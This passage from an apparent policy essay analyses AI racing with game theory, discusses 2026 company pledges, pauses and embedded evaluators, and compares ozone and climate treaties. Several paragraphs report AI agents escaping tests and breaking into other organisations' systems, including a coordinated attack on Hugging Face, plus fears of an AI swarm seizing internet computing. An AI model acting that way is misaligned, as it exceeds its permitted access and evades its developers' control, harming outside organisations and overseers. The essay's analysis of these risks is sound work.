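| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Information raises the risk because it lets teams work out when gambling is worthwhile. A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning without skimping on safety. When everyone's capability is public, the leader considers only the team just behind it and chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity between teams. With enmity at 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

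Both results have exceptions. If μ and enmity are both low, the race can be safer when everything is public than when each team knows only its own capability. With two teams, μ = 1 and enmity 0.5, the chance of disaster is 42 per cent in the first case and 56 per cent in the second. Adding teams can also reduce the risk when each knows only its own capability and skill counts for much more than risk-taking. At μ = 10 and enmity 1, the risk falls from 1.3 per cent with two teams to 0.5 per cent with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

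These percentages depend on invented inputs and are not forecasts. The model's most doubtful assumption is that the race has a finish line and a single winner. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that AI companies may instead be in a perpetual race to stay ahead, and that moving first isn't always an advantage, because followers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. If companies lose little by being second, they have less reason to cut back on safety.

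### Five factors that help

Askell and her co-authors identify five factors that would make a company willing to develop AI responsibly when it can't be sure that others will. Each factor corresponds to a number in the stag hunt above.

| Factor | Meaning | In the stag hunt | An example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | More confidence that others will cooperate | The probability *p* | Outsiders confirm what a rival is doing |
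| Shared upside | Mutual restraint is worth more | The 4 | Customers pay more for safe products |
| Low exposure | Restraining alone costs less | The 0 | Customers wait for a careful company's late release |
| Low advantage | Rushing alone gains less | The 3 | A regulator fines the company that cut corners |
| Shared downside | A mutual race is worth less | The 2 | Courts hold every careless company liable |

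Improving any one of the four payoffs by a single point lowers the confidence needed for restraint from 67 per cent to 50. Policymakers who cannot build trust directly can therefore improve the payoffs so that restraint requires less trust. Games like chicken are an exception, because in them more trust in the other side weakens the case for restraint.

The factors also help to explain why drug companies, which gain a great deal by reaching the market early, don't all race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and the risk of losing customers already deter them from selling unsafe products. Voluntary schemes have a mixed record. The US nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice, has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, perhaps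 because a government regulator with the power to punish backs it.

The weakest part of their framework is that it treats cooperation as all or nothing. They admit that real companies can cooperate by degrees, or break an agreement without anyone knowing for sure.

### Recent models of a US–China race

Most of the newer formal work models two players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to AGI between two identical sides and calls this consistent with the current US–China race, while allowing that companies and smaller states may be players too. But the United States has about five times China's share of the leading supercomputing power, so the two sides are not very alike. The model also assumes that both sides learn about safety at the same fixed rate, which leaves out the choice of how much to spend on safety research, where free riding would appear.

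*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a state's security as its own AI capability minus a "rivalry coefficient" times its rival's capability. Safety work slows capability growth, so a state that pauses alone becomes less secure, and the paper concludes that both sides will cut safety to the minimum viable level. That conclusion follows largely from the formula, which has no term for accidents. The paper calls the situation a "prisoner's dilemma", but whether it is one depends on the coefficient. If the coefficient is above 1, two states that advance equally both become less secure and would do better to stop together. If it is below 1, both become more secure by racing, which makes the situation a deadlock unless the harm from unsafe AI is counted separately.

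*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) takes the opposite position, that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Countries would have to see winning alone as worse than stopping together, as in the stag hunt.

The most useful of the new models, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), shows when to expect each outcome. It covers two companies, though Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Each company can increase its capability at any speed from zero to a maximum, and can change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, slower than the companies' top speed. There is no risk of disaster as long as the more advanced company's capability stays at or below the level of safety knowledge. Above that level, a disaster can happen at any time, and the risk never falls as the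 gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. Until then, each company's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's.

When the risk is low, the only equilibrium (a situation in which neither side gains by changing course alone) is for both companies to race. When the risk is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and each company paces itself out of self-interest. In between, racing and pacing are both equilibria, much as in a stag hunt, and the outcome depends on what the companies expect of each other.

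An example shows how much risk profit-seeking companies might accept. Suppose that two companies' profits grow by 10 per cent a year if both race and by 5 per cent if both keep pace with safety. By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, pacing together is worth more to them only if racing carries a disaster risk of at least about 5 per cent a year, or nearly 40 per cent over ten years. Below that, both prefer to race, even if they trust each other completely. The calculation counts only the companies' lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh say that companies which also cared about the harm to society would find pacing easier to sustain.

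Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities until release, because a company that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. In the older model in *Racing to the Precipice*, knowledge of rivals makes things worse because teams choose their safety level only once and can use the information only to decide how much risk to take. Companies in the newer model keep watching each other and can speed up if a rival does, so information makes restraint enforceable. Real developers adjust their plans constantly, which favours the newer result, but a company that believed it was a few months from a decisive lead might act more like a team in the older model.

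*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026) separates the pressure to race into impatience, the hazard that each laboratory imposes on the others, and the contest over who wins the prize. Each calls for a different remedy. Liability, for example, addresses the hazard but doesn't stop companies fighting over the prize. The paper also summarises work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who find that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed. This agrees with most of the older model's results on the number of teams.

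### Do governments free ride?

Spending on safety institutes is a possible test of free riding, because everyone can use the methods and findings they publish. Britain put an initial £100 million in 2023 into the taskforce that became its institute. Congress allowed the American institute up to $10 million for the 2024 fiscal year, and Canada's 2024 budget set aside C$50 million over five years for a Canadian one. These are opening sums for different periods, so a precise ranking would mean little.

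Still, this pattern doesn't fit simple free riding, in which the party with the most at stake pays the most and smaller parties rely on it. The United States hosts most of the frontier developers, yet it initially put in far less public money than Britain did. It may have been relying on British tests or on the safety teams of American companies, or it may have thought the risk was small. Britain was also paying for benefits it could keep, such as expert staff and influence over the companies. A budget doesn't show which of these motives was at work, so it is weak evidence for free riding, racing or waiting.

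### Pledges and pauses

Companies have given better evidence, because several have said what they would do if others stopped. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a way for leading developers to slow or pause together. It conceded that pausing alone would be easier for a company but would mostly give the lead to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported that Anthropic loosely modelled the idea on arms control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, and wanted companies to be able to show credibly that they had complied.

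A company in a stag hunt would ask for a joint pause, but so would one in a prisoner's dilemma that meant to cheat, since asking requires no sacrifice while no joint pause is on offer. The two would act differently only if rivals verifiably stopped and the company had to decide whether to follow.

Anthropic's change to its pledge in February 2026 is more telling because it concerned the company's own conduct. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and it dropped that promise for cases where it had no significant lead over a competitor. It acted much as the leader does in *Racing to the Precipice* when capabilities are public, choosing less safety as its lead shrinks. The change would also be rational for a player in a stag hunt who has lost confidence in the others. Either way, it is evidence against relying on one company's promise to hold back while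 its rivals remain free to catch up.

But OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their own work in 2026, without waiting for others, after their agents had got into other organisations' systems. In the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, a player who holds back alone gets the worst payoff. These pauses were probably in the companies' own interest. A company whose agents break out of a test needs to fix the test, and another breach could bring lawsuits and new laws. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The pauses were also limited and temporary. They fit none of the three games, and they are little evidence of whether a company would give up a profitable system that endangered only other people.

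Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, which asked the US government to support joint work with other countries on the tools that a slowdown would require. Most of the signatories do not decide what states or companies do. Their request makes sense if they think developers would slow down once they could check on each other, as in the stag hunt. But signing required little of them, and their beliefs about the companies may be wrong.

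### One commitment that a rival matched

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, turned the idea into a plan in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face as a coordinated group. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's computing equipment. His plan had three steps:

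1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to taking the first step immediately and on its own, but not to slowing down alone. This order fits a stag hunt, because evaluators make each company more confident in the others before any of them has to give up much.

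Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need for pacing and promised to match the first step, while Elon Musk of xAI wrote only "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Investors had given both Anthropic and xAI reasons to keep going, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time and xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its development.

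Altman's matching promise of outside scrutiny is still the clearest case of reciprocity on record. In a prisoner's dilemma without penalties, he would have done better to let Anthropic bear the cost and intrusion alone. But he was answering for the Hugging Face attack, so the promise had some value for OpenAI whatever Anthropic did. What the two companies then delivered is a better test of reciprocity.

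Anthropic moved first, giving access in October to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Under the terms reported in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees got company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, excluding customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. The terms also prevented Anthropic from vetoing their findings but let it require narrow redactions, which METR could challenge in public. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published.

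METR's first report under the arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers.

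The stag hunt remedy faces a serious obstacle because rivals need to know what Anthropic is doing before they will trust it, and some of that information would help them overtake it. They can rely on METR's assessment instead, which avoids the problem if they trust METR and if METR can see enough of Anthropic's work.

OpenAI followed with its own version on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as assessors. ITPro reports that METR was to examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, with defined limits on access, to find out whether models try to undermine their developers' control.

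Critics thought this fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI answered that no standard for such work existed yet, that assessors could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme did not meet the September pledge. He noticed that OpenAI's announcement linked the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies had promised outside assessment, and left out Altman's stronger promise.

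It is unclear whether OpenAI cheated. Altman pledged to match Anthropic, and OpenAI delivered something weaker, so it seems to be benefiting from a rival's openness while offering less of its own. But nobody had defined "employee-like access", and Anthropic's version also had gaps. Askell and her co-authors foresaw that an agreement could be too vague for anyone to say whether a company had broken it. Part of the problem was the lack of a common standard, and agreeing on one is a coordination problem, which is much easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma. If OpenAI still offers less once there is a standard, free riding will be a more plausible explanation.

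### Can competition pull safety upwards?

Amodei has long argued that competition can produce a "race to the top", in which one company shows that a careful practice is possible and others copy it (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then nearly always become more interested in it. He thinks customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

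In the first table, good recruits and loyal customers would raise a lone restrainer's payoff, say from 0 to 3. This is an improvement, because a company would now rather restrain than join a mutual race. But it would still gain by rushing if its rival restrained, 5 against 4, so the prisoner's dilemma has become a game of chicken. The likely result is one careful company and one reckless one, with neither able to gain by switching. To get two careful companies, the market would also have to punish the lone rusher, and the public often can't tell which company that is.

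Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that by building powerful AI to set an example, Anthropic pushes rivals to go faster as well as to be more careful. He also thinks the standard it sets is still far too low. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, and that a company can set an example from second place, though less powerfully, which weakens the case for being first. Amodei's evidence from recruitment is an insider's impression, and it concerns practices that a rival can adopt without giving up much.

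By November Amodei was no longer relying on example alone and proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. A law that binds every American developer is the standard remedy for a prisoner's dilemma among them, and a company that asks for one admits that trust may not be enough. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

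No legislature can bind both the United States and China, and for these two countries Amodei wants to combine coordination on safety with restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his condition that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader that knows its rival's position chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity between them. Chip controls would therefore make the leader more careful if they lengthened its lead, but any increase in enmity would reduce that effect. If they doubled both the lead, from 0.2 to 0.4, and the enmity, from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety level would stay at 0.4.

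## How have ozone and climate treaties dealt with free riding?

No legislature can bind both the United States and China, so an AI agreement between them would last only as long as both preferred staying in it to leaving. Governments have had the same problem with the ozone layer and the climate since the 1980s. They ended almost all use of ozone-destroying chemicals, but greenhouse gas emissions kept rising.

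Economists call an agreement self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining, even without a higher authority to compel them. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) concluded that such agreements can do little when many countries share a resource. *Strategies for the international protection of the environment* (Carraro and Siniscalco, 1993) was slightly more hopeful, finding that stable coalitions tend to include only a fraction of the negotiating countries but that payments between countries could enlarge them.

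### Why stable treaties are small

In the simplest version of the theory, each of N states can contribute to a public good, say by cutting pollution. Contributing costs a state *c* and gives every state, including the contributor, a benefit of *b*. No state contributes alone, because *b* is less than *c*. All would be better off if every state contributed, because *c* is less than N times *b*.

Suppose *k* states sign a treaty and do whatever is best for them as a group. One member's contribution is worth *kb* to the group, so the members contribute only if *kb* is at least *c*. The treaty therefore needs at least *c*/*b* members, rounded up to a whole number.

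A treaty of exactly that size is stable. If a member left, the others would no longer find it worthwhile to contribute, and the leaver would lose the benefit. If an outsider joined, it would give up *c* and gain only *b*. In a larger treaty, any member can leave without stopping the others and gains *c* − *b*, so members leave until the treaty shrinks to the minimum.

With ten states, a benefit *b* of 2 and a cost *c* of 5, *c*/*b* is 2.5, so the minimum is three members. The table shows what each state gets under treaties of three different sizes.

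| Members | Each member gets | A member would get by leaving | Each outsider gets | An outsider would get by joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| 10 | 15 | 18 | – | – |

Only the treaty with three members survives. Its members get 1 each and the seven countries outside it get 6 each, for a total of 45. If all ten countries cooperated, each would get 15, for a total of 150, but any one of them could get 18 by leaving.

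The treaty would not gain members if there were more states. With 190 states, three would still contribute and 187 would free ride. A large membership isn't a sign of success either. If contributing cost 15 instead of 5, the treaty would need eight members, but full cooperation would be worth only 5 to each state.

More realistic models give similar results. *Modesty pays* (Finus 2004) reports that the stable number of signatories is small under a wide range of assumptions about costs and benefits, and that treaties among so few countries are only marginally better than no treaty. In the model in *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015), each country chooses how far to cut its emissions, and costs rise steeply as the cuts deepen. If the countries are identical, only coalitions of two or three are stable. Ten such countries would form five pairs, and the average price on carbon emissions would be a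 fifth of the efficient level.

All these models assume that the remaining members notice when one stops contributing and respond by cutting their own contributions. If they don't notice, even the three-member treaty fails, because a member can stop contributing and still benefit from the other two members' contributions.

### Payments and penalties

The three members in the example could pay a fourth state to join. Joining would reduce its payoff from 6 to 3, but its contribution would bring the three members 2 each, or 6 in total. They could therefore compensate it for its loss of 3 and split the remaining 3. They could even pay all seven outsiders to join and still get 8 each instead of 1. But each of the original three would then do better by leaving and letting the other two pay, which is why Carraro and Siniscalco say that expanding a coalition requires some form of commitment.

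Nordhaus thinks payments can also make a treaty less stable. If three regions share a surplus of 300 equally, two of them can propose a split of 110, 110 and 80 and outvote the third. The region that loses can then offer one of the winners a better deal, and the same is true of any other division, so no division is stable.

Suppose instead that each member restricts its trade with outsiders, which costs an outsider half a point for every member. A state that leaves the treaty of ten now gets 18 minus 4.5, or 13.5, which is less than the 15 it gets by staying. Full participation is then stable, but so is a treaty with three members, because three members can impose a penalty of only 1.5 points. An outsider gains by joining only when at least seven states already belong.

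Getting states to join such a treaty is therefore largely a coordination problem. Barrett's *International Cooperation and the International Commons* makes this point about trade sanctions in general, and adds that the underlying problem of supplying the public good can still be a prisoner's dilemma. Negotiators must get participation past the tipping point, for example by agreeing that the treaty will take effect only once enough countries have ratified it.

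### The Montreal Protocol

The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying it. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to limit CFCs and some related chemicals, and they later tightened the limits into a near-total phase-out.

The Montreal Protocol bars its members from trading the controlled chemicals with countries outside it. A country that stayed out could not buy the chemicals from members, or profit by selling CFCs to members that had stopped making them. The protocol could not take effect until at least eleven countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so the trade ban began with a bloc large enough to hurt outsiders.

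Poorer countries had done little to damage the ozone layer and did not want to pay to repair it. In 1990 the members of the Montreal Protocol set up a fund to cover those countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. Barrett thinks the fund mainly changed which countries had to be held to their commitments. Rich countries still had to cut their own use of CFCs, but the harder task was now getting them to keep paying into the fund. Without that money, poor countries would have had little reason to take part.

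Every member of the UN has joined the Montreal Protocol, and its parties have phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals it controls. No other environmental treaty has combined such wide participation with such deep cuts. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

But the Montreal Protocol was also an easier case than most. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest of them expected to sell the substitutes. The US government calculated that preventing cancers would be worth far more than the controls would cost, even if the United States acted alone. In the model's terms, *b* was greater than *c* for the United States, so it had no reason to free ride. The trade ban and the fund do more to explain why other countries followed than why the United States acted.

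Scientists can also detect violations of the ozone treaty by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising for several years, and monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped them trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down and the emissions fell. The scientists did not need China's permission to take the measurements. Air measurements would not reveal a secret AI training run, because it releases nothing distinctive into the atmosphere.

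### The Kyoto Protocol

Governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol to the UN's climate convention ten years after the Montreal Protocol. High-income countries agreed to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to 5 per cent below 1990 levels in 2008 to 2012, according to *Climate Clubs to Overcome Free-Riding* in Issues in Science and Technology. Each of these countries had its own limit and could buy emission rights from the others. Developing countries had no limits.

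Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, says that an effective climate treaty has to get countries to join, get members to comply, and do both while requiring large cuts. He thought Kyoto failed on all three counts:

- The United States helped to design the treaty but never ratified it. China and India joined because the treaty did not require them to cut emissions, and Russia joined because its limit was far above what it was emitting after the collapse of Soviet industry.
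- Canada had promised to cut emissions to 6 per cent below their 1990 level. By 2005 they were 25 per cent above it, and its government had given up on the target. Spain was even further from the limit it had accepted within the European Union's joint target.
- Even if every country had joined and complied, global emissions would have kept rising.

Fixing one of these failures could make another worse. When the United States refused to ratify, Canada and Japan demanded more credit for the carbon absorbed by their forests and land. They got it and stayed in the treaty, but they then had to cut their emissions by less.

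Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that missed its limit was supposed to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30 per cent. But it could escape the penalty by not accepting a limit for that period, or by leaving. Canada announced its withdrawal in December 2011 and was out a year later, before anyone could hold it to account. The 36 countries that kept binding limits to the end of the period all met them, though nine did so only by buying credits. Compliance was better than Barrett had feared in 2008, but this owed a good deal to the financial crisis, the surplus of emission allowances in eastern Europe and the departure of Canada, the country most likely to miss its limit.

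A good compliance record can therefore be misleading. Barrett notes that states generally comply with the treaties they sign, and that one explanation is the damage to their reputation if they don't. Another is that governments mostly sign treaties that require what they already intend to do. Canada's exit suggests that reputation has some influence, since its government chose to leave rather than openly breach the treaty, but not enough to make Canada cut its emissions.

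Nordhaus simulated the Kyoto Protocol in a model of 15 regions. The simulations started with a coalition of the countries that had accepted limits, and there was no penalty for leaving. In every simulation the coalition collapsed until no region was cutting emissions more than it would have done alone. The model assumes that governments care only about their national economic welfare. The European Union kept its commitments and took on further ones, so governments are evidently somewhat more cooperative than the model assumes.

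### The Paris Agreement

In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments stopped trying to negotiate each other's emissions limits and let each country write its own pledge. The shared aim is to keep warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C. Each country reports on its progress and must submit a new pledge every five years, which is supposed to be more ambitious than the last, but there is no penalty for failing to meet a pledge.

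Nearly every state joined the Paris Agreement, including China and India, but the United States has left twice. Donald Trump's first administration gave notice in November 2019, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. The Niskanen Center observed that the country could leave without any contractual penalty because the agreement was voluntary. The United States rejoined under Joe Biden in February 2021, but Trump gave notice again in January 2025. The second withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, leaving the United States outside the agreement with Iran, Libya and Yemen. Trump also ordered a withdrawal from the UN's underlying climate convention that month.

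The other members of the Paris Agreement did not leave when the United States did. This counts in the agreement's favour, because in the basic model the departure of a large contributor should make the others stop contributing. It may also mean that little of what they contributed depended on the United States. When another country leaves, a government is more likely to keep a pledge it made for its own reasons than one it made in exchange for that country's efforts.

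In 2025 the UN Environment Programme estimated that existing policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century, and that fully carrying out countries' pledges under the Paris Agreement would limit it to between 2.3°C and 2.5°C. In 2015 the projection was 3°C to 3.5°C. Part of the improvement comes from cheap solar panels, wind turbines and batteries, which countries have their own reasons to want. The agreement may have encouraged governments to support these technologies, but it is hard to say how much.

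In *How to Fix Failing Global Climate Accords* (Foreign Affairs, 2020), Nordhaus grouped the Paris Agreement with the Kyoto Protocol as a voluntary arrangement that invites free riding. That is a fair description of the incentives, but Paris got pledges from countries that had refused binding limits, and it gave governments a regular occasion to compare those pledges. A similar AI agreement would probably attract wide membership and bring in useful information, but it would do little to restrain a government that thought it was about to win an AI race.

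### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus designed his climate club to make staying out expensive. Members would set a domestic carbon price at or above an agreed target, by any method they chose, and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He chose tariffs partly because small ones can benefit the country that imposes them. Governments are reluctant to use many other sanctions because they hurt both sides.

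His model shows how a tariff could change the United States' decision about whether to join. The example assumes that the target price is $25 a ton of carbon dioxide and that the other high-income countries have joined. The figures are in billions of dollars a year, for the world economy of 2011.

| Tariff on outsiders | US net benefit if it joins | US net benefit if it stays out | Gain from joining |
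|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4 per cent | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

Much of the gain in the second row comes from tariffs that the United States would charge the countries still outside. That part of the gain would shrink as more countries joined, but the penalty for staying outside would grow because more countries would impose it.

Nordhaus ran the model for four target prices and tariffs from zero to 10 per cent. With no tariff, no region joined at any price. At $12.50 or $25 a ton, tariffs of 2 or 3 per cent were enough for full participation. At $50 a ton, a tariff of 5 per cent secured more than 90 per cent of the potential gains. At $100 a ton, even a 10 per cent tariff did not bring in every region.

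The club fails at high carbon prices because the cost of joining rises while the tariff stays the same, so the penalty works least well when climate damage is most serious. If global damage is $25 a ton, a country that bears a tenth of it would choose a price of $2.50 on its own and would have to raise it to $25 to join. If the damage is $100 a ton, the country would have to go from $10 to $100, and each further cut in emissions costs more than the last.

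The results also assume that outsiders do not retaliate. Nordhaus proposed changing trade law to forbid retaliation, and warned that a club could damage an open trading system that took decades to build. Countries may well retaliate, as China did in 2025 when it answered higher US tariffs with its own tariffs and limits on exports of rare-earth metals.

Trade penalties have worked on a smaller scale. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against them. Barrett describes how the European Union (EU) then prepared tariffs on politically sensitive goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state that could decide the next presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the EU's took effect. The threat was credible because WTO rules allowed it and the EU had reason to carry it out. But to comply,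 the United States had to give up only some protection for one industry.

Governments have not created the club that Nordhaus described. The G7 countries founded a Climate Club in 2022, but it has no penalty tariff. The European Union's carbon border charge, which began to apply to steel, cement and a few other imports in January 2026, is closer to his proposal. But the charge is based on the emissions from making each product, and Nordhaus expected such charges to do little to bring countries into an agreement. For instance, the United States exports less than 1 per cent of the electricity it generates, so a charge on those exports would give it almost no reason to clean up its power stations.

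### Groups facing a shared catastrophe

These treaties address harm that grows with each ton of pollution. Some people worry that climate change also has thresholds beyond which the damage suddenly becomes much worse. A threshold changes the incentives because a single contribution can decide whether everyone suffers the catastrophe.

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, tested this with 30 groups of six students. Each student started with €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. Students kept what they had left if their group had paid in €120 by the end; otherwise, they faced a known chance of losing all of it. An equal share of the target was €20, so a student who paid that much in a successful group went home with €20.

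| Chance of loss if the group fell short | Average take-home if nobody paid anything | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50 per cent | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10 per cent | €36 | 0 of 10 |

When the risk was 10 per cent, paying nothing was sensible for the group as well as for each student. The 90 per cent case is more worrying because half the groups failed even though everyone knew the target and the danger, and paying was clearly better than near-certain loss. Most of the failed groups came close. It was tempting to pay a little less and hope that someone else would make up the difference.

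### When nobody knows where the threshold is

The students knew exactly how much they needed to pay to avoid catastrophe. In 2012 Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg compared groups that knew this threshold with groups that knew only a range. Most groups that knew the threshold avoided catastrophe, but cooperation collapsed in the groups that knew only a range. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be made little difference.

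They then ran an experiment to see how much uncertainty it took. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes the experiment. Each of ten players could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each. Every chip bought paid each player €0.05. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, each player lost €15. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but they could break their pledges.

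When players knew that the threshold was 150 chips, each player's fair share was ten cheap chips and five expensive ones, which together cost €6. If the other nine players had each bought fifteen chips, the tenth would lose more by free riding (€15) than by buying a fair share (€6).

Uncertainty about the threshold restored the incentive to free ride. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip within that range reduced the chance of catastrophe by about 1 percentage point. That reduction was worth €0.15 to the buyer, and the ordinary payment raised the buyer's gain to €0.20, much less than the €1 an expensive chip cost. All ten players together gained €2, so buying the chip benefited the group but left the buyer worse off. Each chip reduced the risk more when the range was narrower, as this table shows.

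| Possible thresholds | Approximate value to the buyer of one more €1 chip | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | Decisive if the others do their share | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0% |

Narrowing the range of uncertainty from 100 chips to 20 did not help groups succeed. They began to succeed only when the range was narrow enough for a chip to be worth more than €1 to its buyer.

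Hurlstone and colleagues asked whether better information would help if it arrived partway through. Their 240 participants played a version of the game in *The collective-risk social dilemma*, in groups of six and over ten rounds. Some knew that the threshold was $120. The rest knew only that it lay somewhere between $0 and $240, and after five rounds some of those received a warning that narrowed the range. Measured against a threshold of $120, the results were:

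| Information | Groups that paid in enough |
|---|---|
| Threshold known from the start | 90% |
| Uncertain throughout | 30% |
| Warning that it was between $84 and $156 | 40% |
| Warning that it was between $108 and $132 | 70% |

The difference between the narrow warning and no warning could be due to chance, since there were only ten groups of each kind. Even after the narrow warning, only a fifth of the groups contributed the $132 needed to be completely safe, although this meant $22 a player instead of $20.

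The groups that stayed uncertain still paid in $101 on average, when the theory predicted that self-interested players would pay only $11. People cooperate more than simple models predict, even when they don't cooperate enough. Neither experiment can show whether governments would do worse, because they answer to voters and industries that would bear the cost, or better, because they have diplomats and years in which to bargain.

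### Few parties, but rivals

The parties that matter most for frontier AI are far fewer than the 190 or so that share the climate. In the first example, a treaty needed three members however many states there were. If only three states could build dangerous AI, the stable treaty would include all of them. Barrett also finds that small groups cooperate more easily, partly because countries that deal with each other often can return favours and punish cheating. Nordhaus suggests that the 2014 climate deal between the United States and China may be an example of a small stable coalition. That deal helped lead to the Paris Agreement a year later.

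Bargaining and monitoring would also be easier with few parties. Inspectors would have a limited number of data centres to watch, and a state could tell fairly easily which other states it was waiting on. If one of three broke the agreement, the other two would have a strong reason to respond, because they would lose everything they had gained from it.

But AI made by a few developers could still harm many countries. In Nordhaus's model, a country acting alone considers only the damage it suffers itself, which he assumes is proportional to its share of the world economy. The United States has about a quarter of the world economy and China about a sixth. If damage from AI accidents were distributed in the same way, the two countries would still ignore more than half of it when weighing the cost of safety, even if they had a treaty with each other. This matters less for a catastrophe so large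 that either country would pay to prevent it just to protect itself.

Rivalry is the more serious objection. A country that keeps burning coal while others cut their emissions saves money and may attract some of their heavy industry, whereas one that keeps developing AI while others hold back may gain a military or commercial lead over them. The reward for defecting is larger with AI, and it increases with the number of other countries that keep their word. In the treaty with three members, each gained only 1 from cooperating, so a lead worth more than 1 would be enough to break it up, even if the other two responded as soon as they found out.

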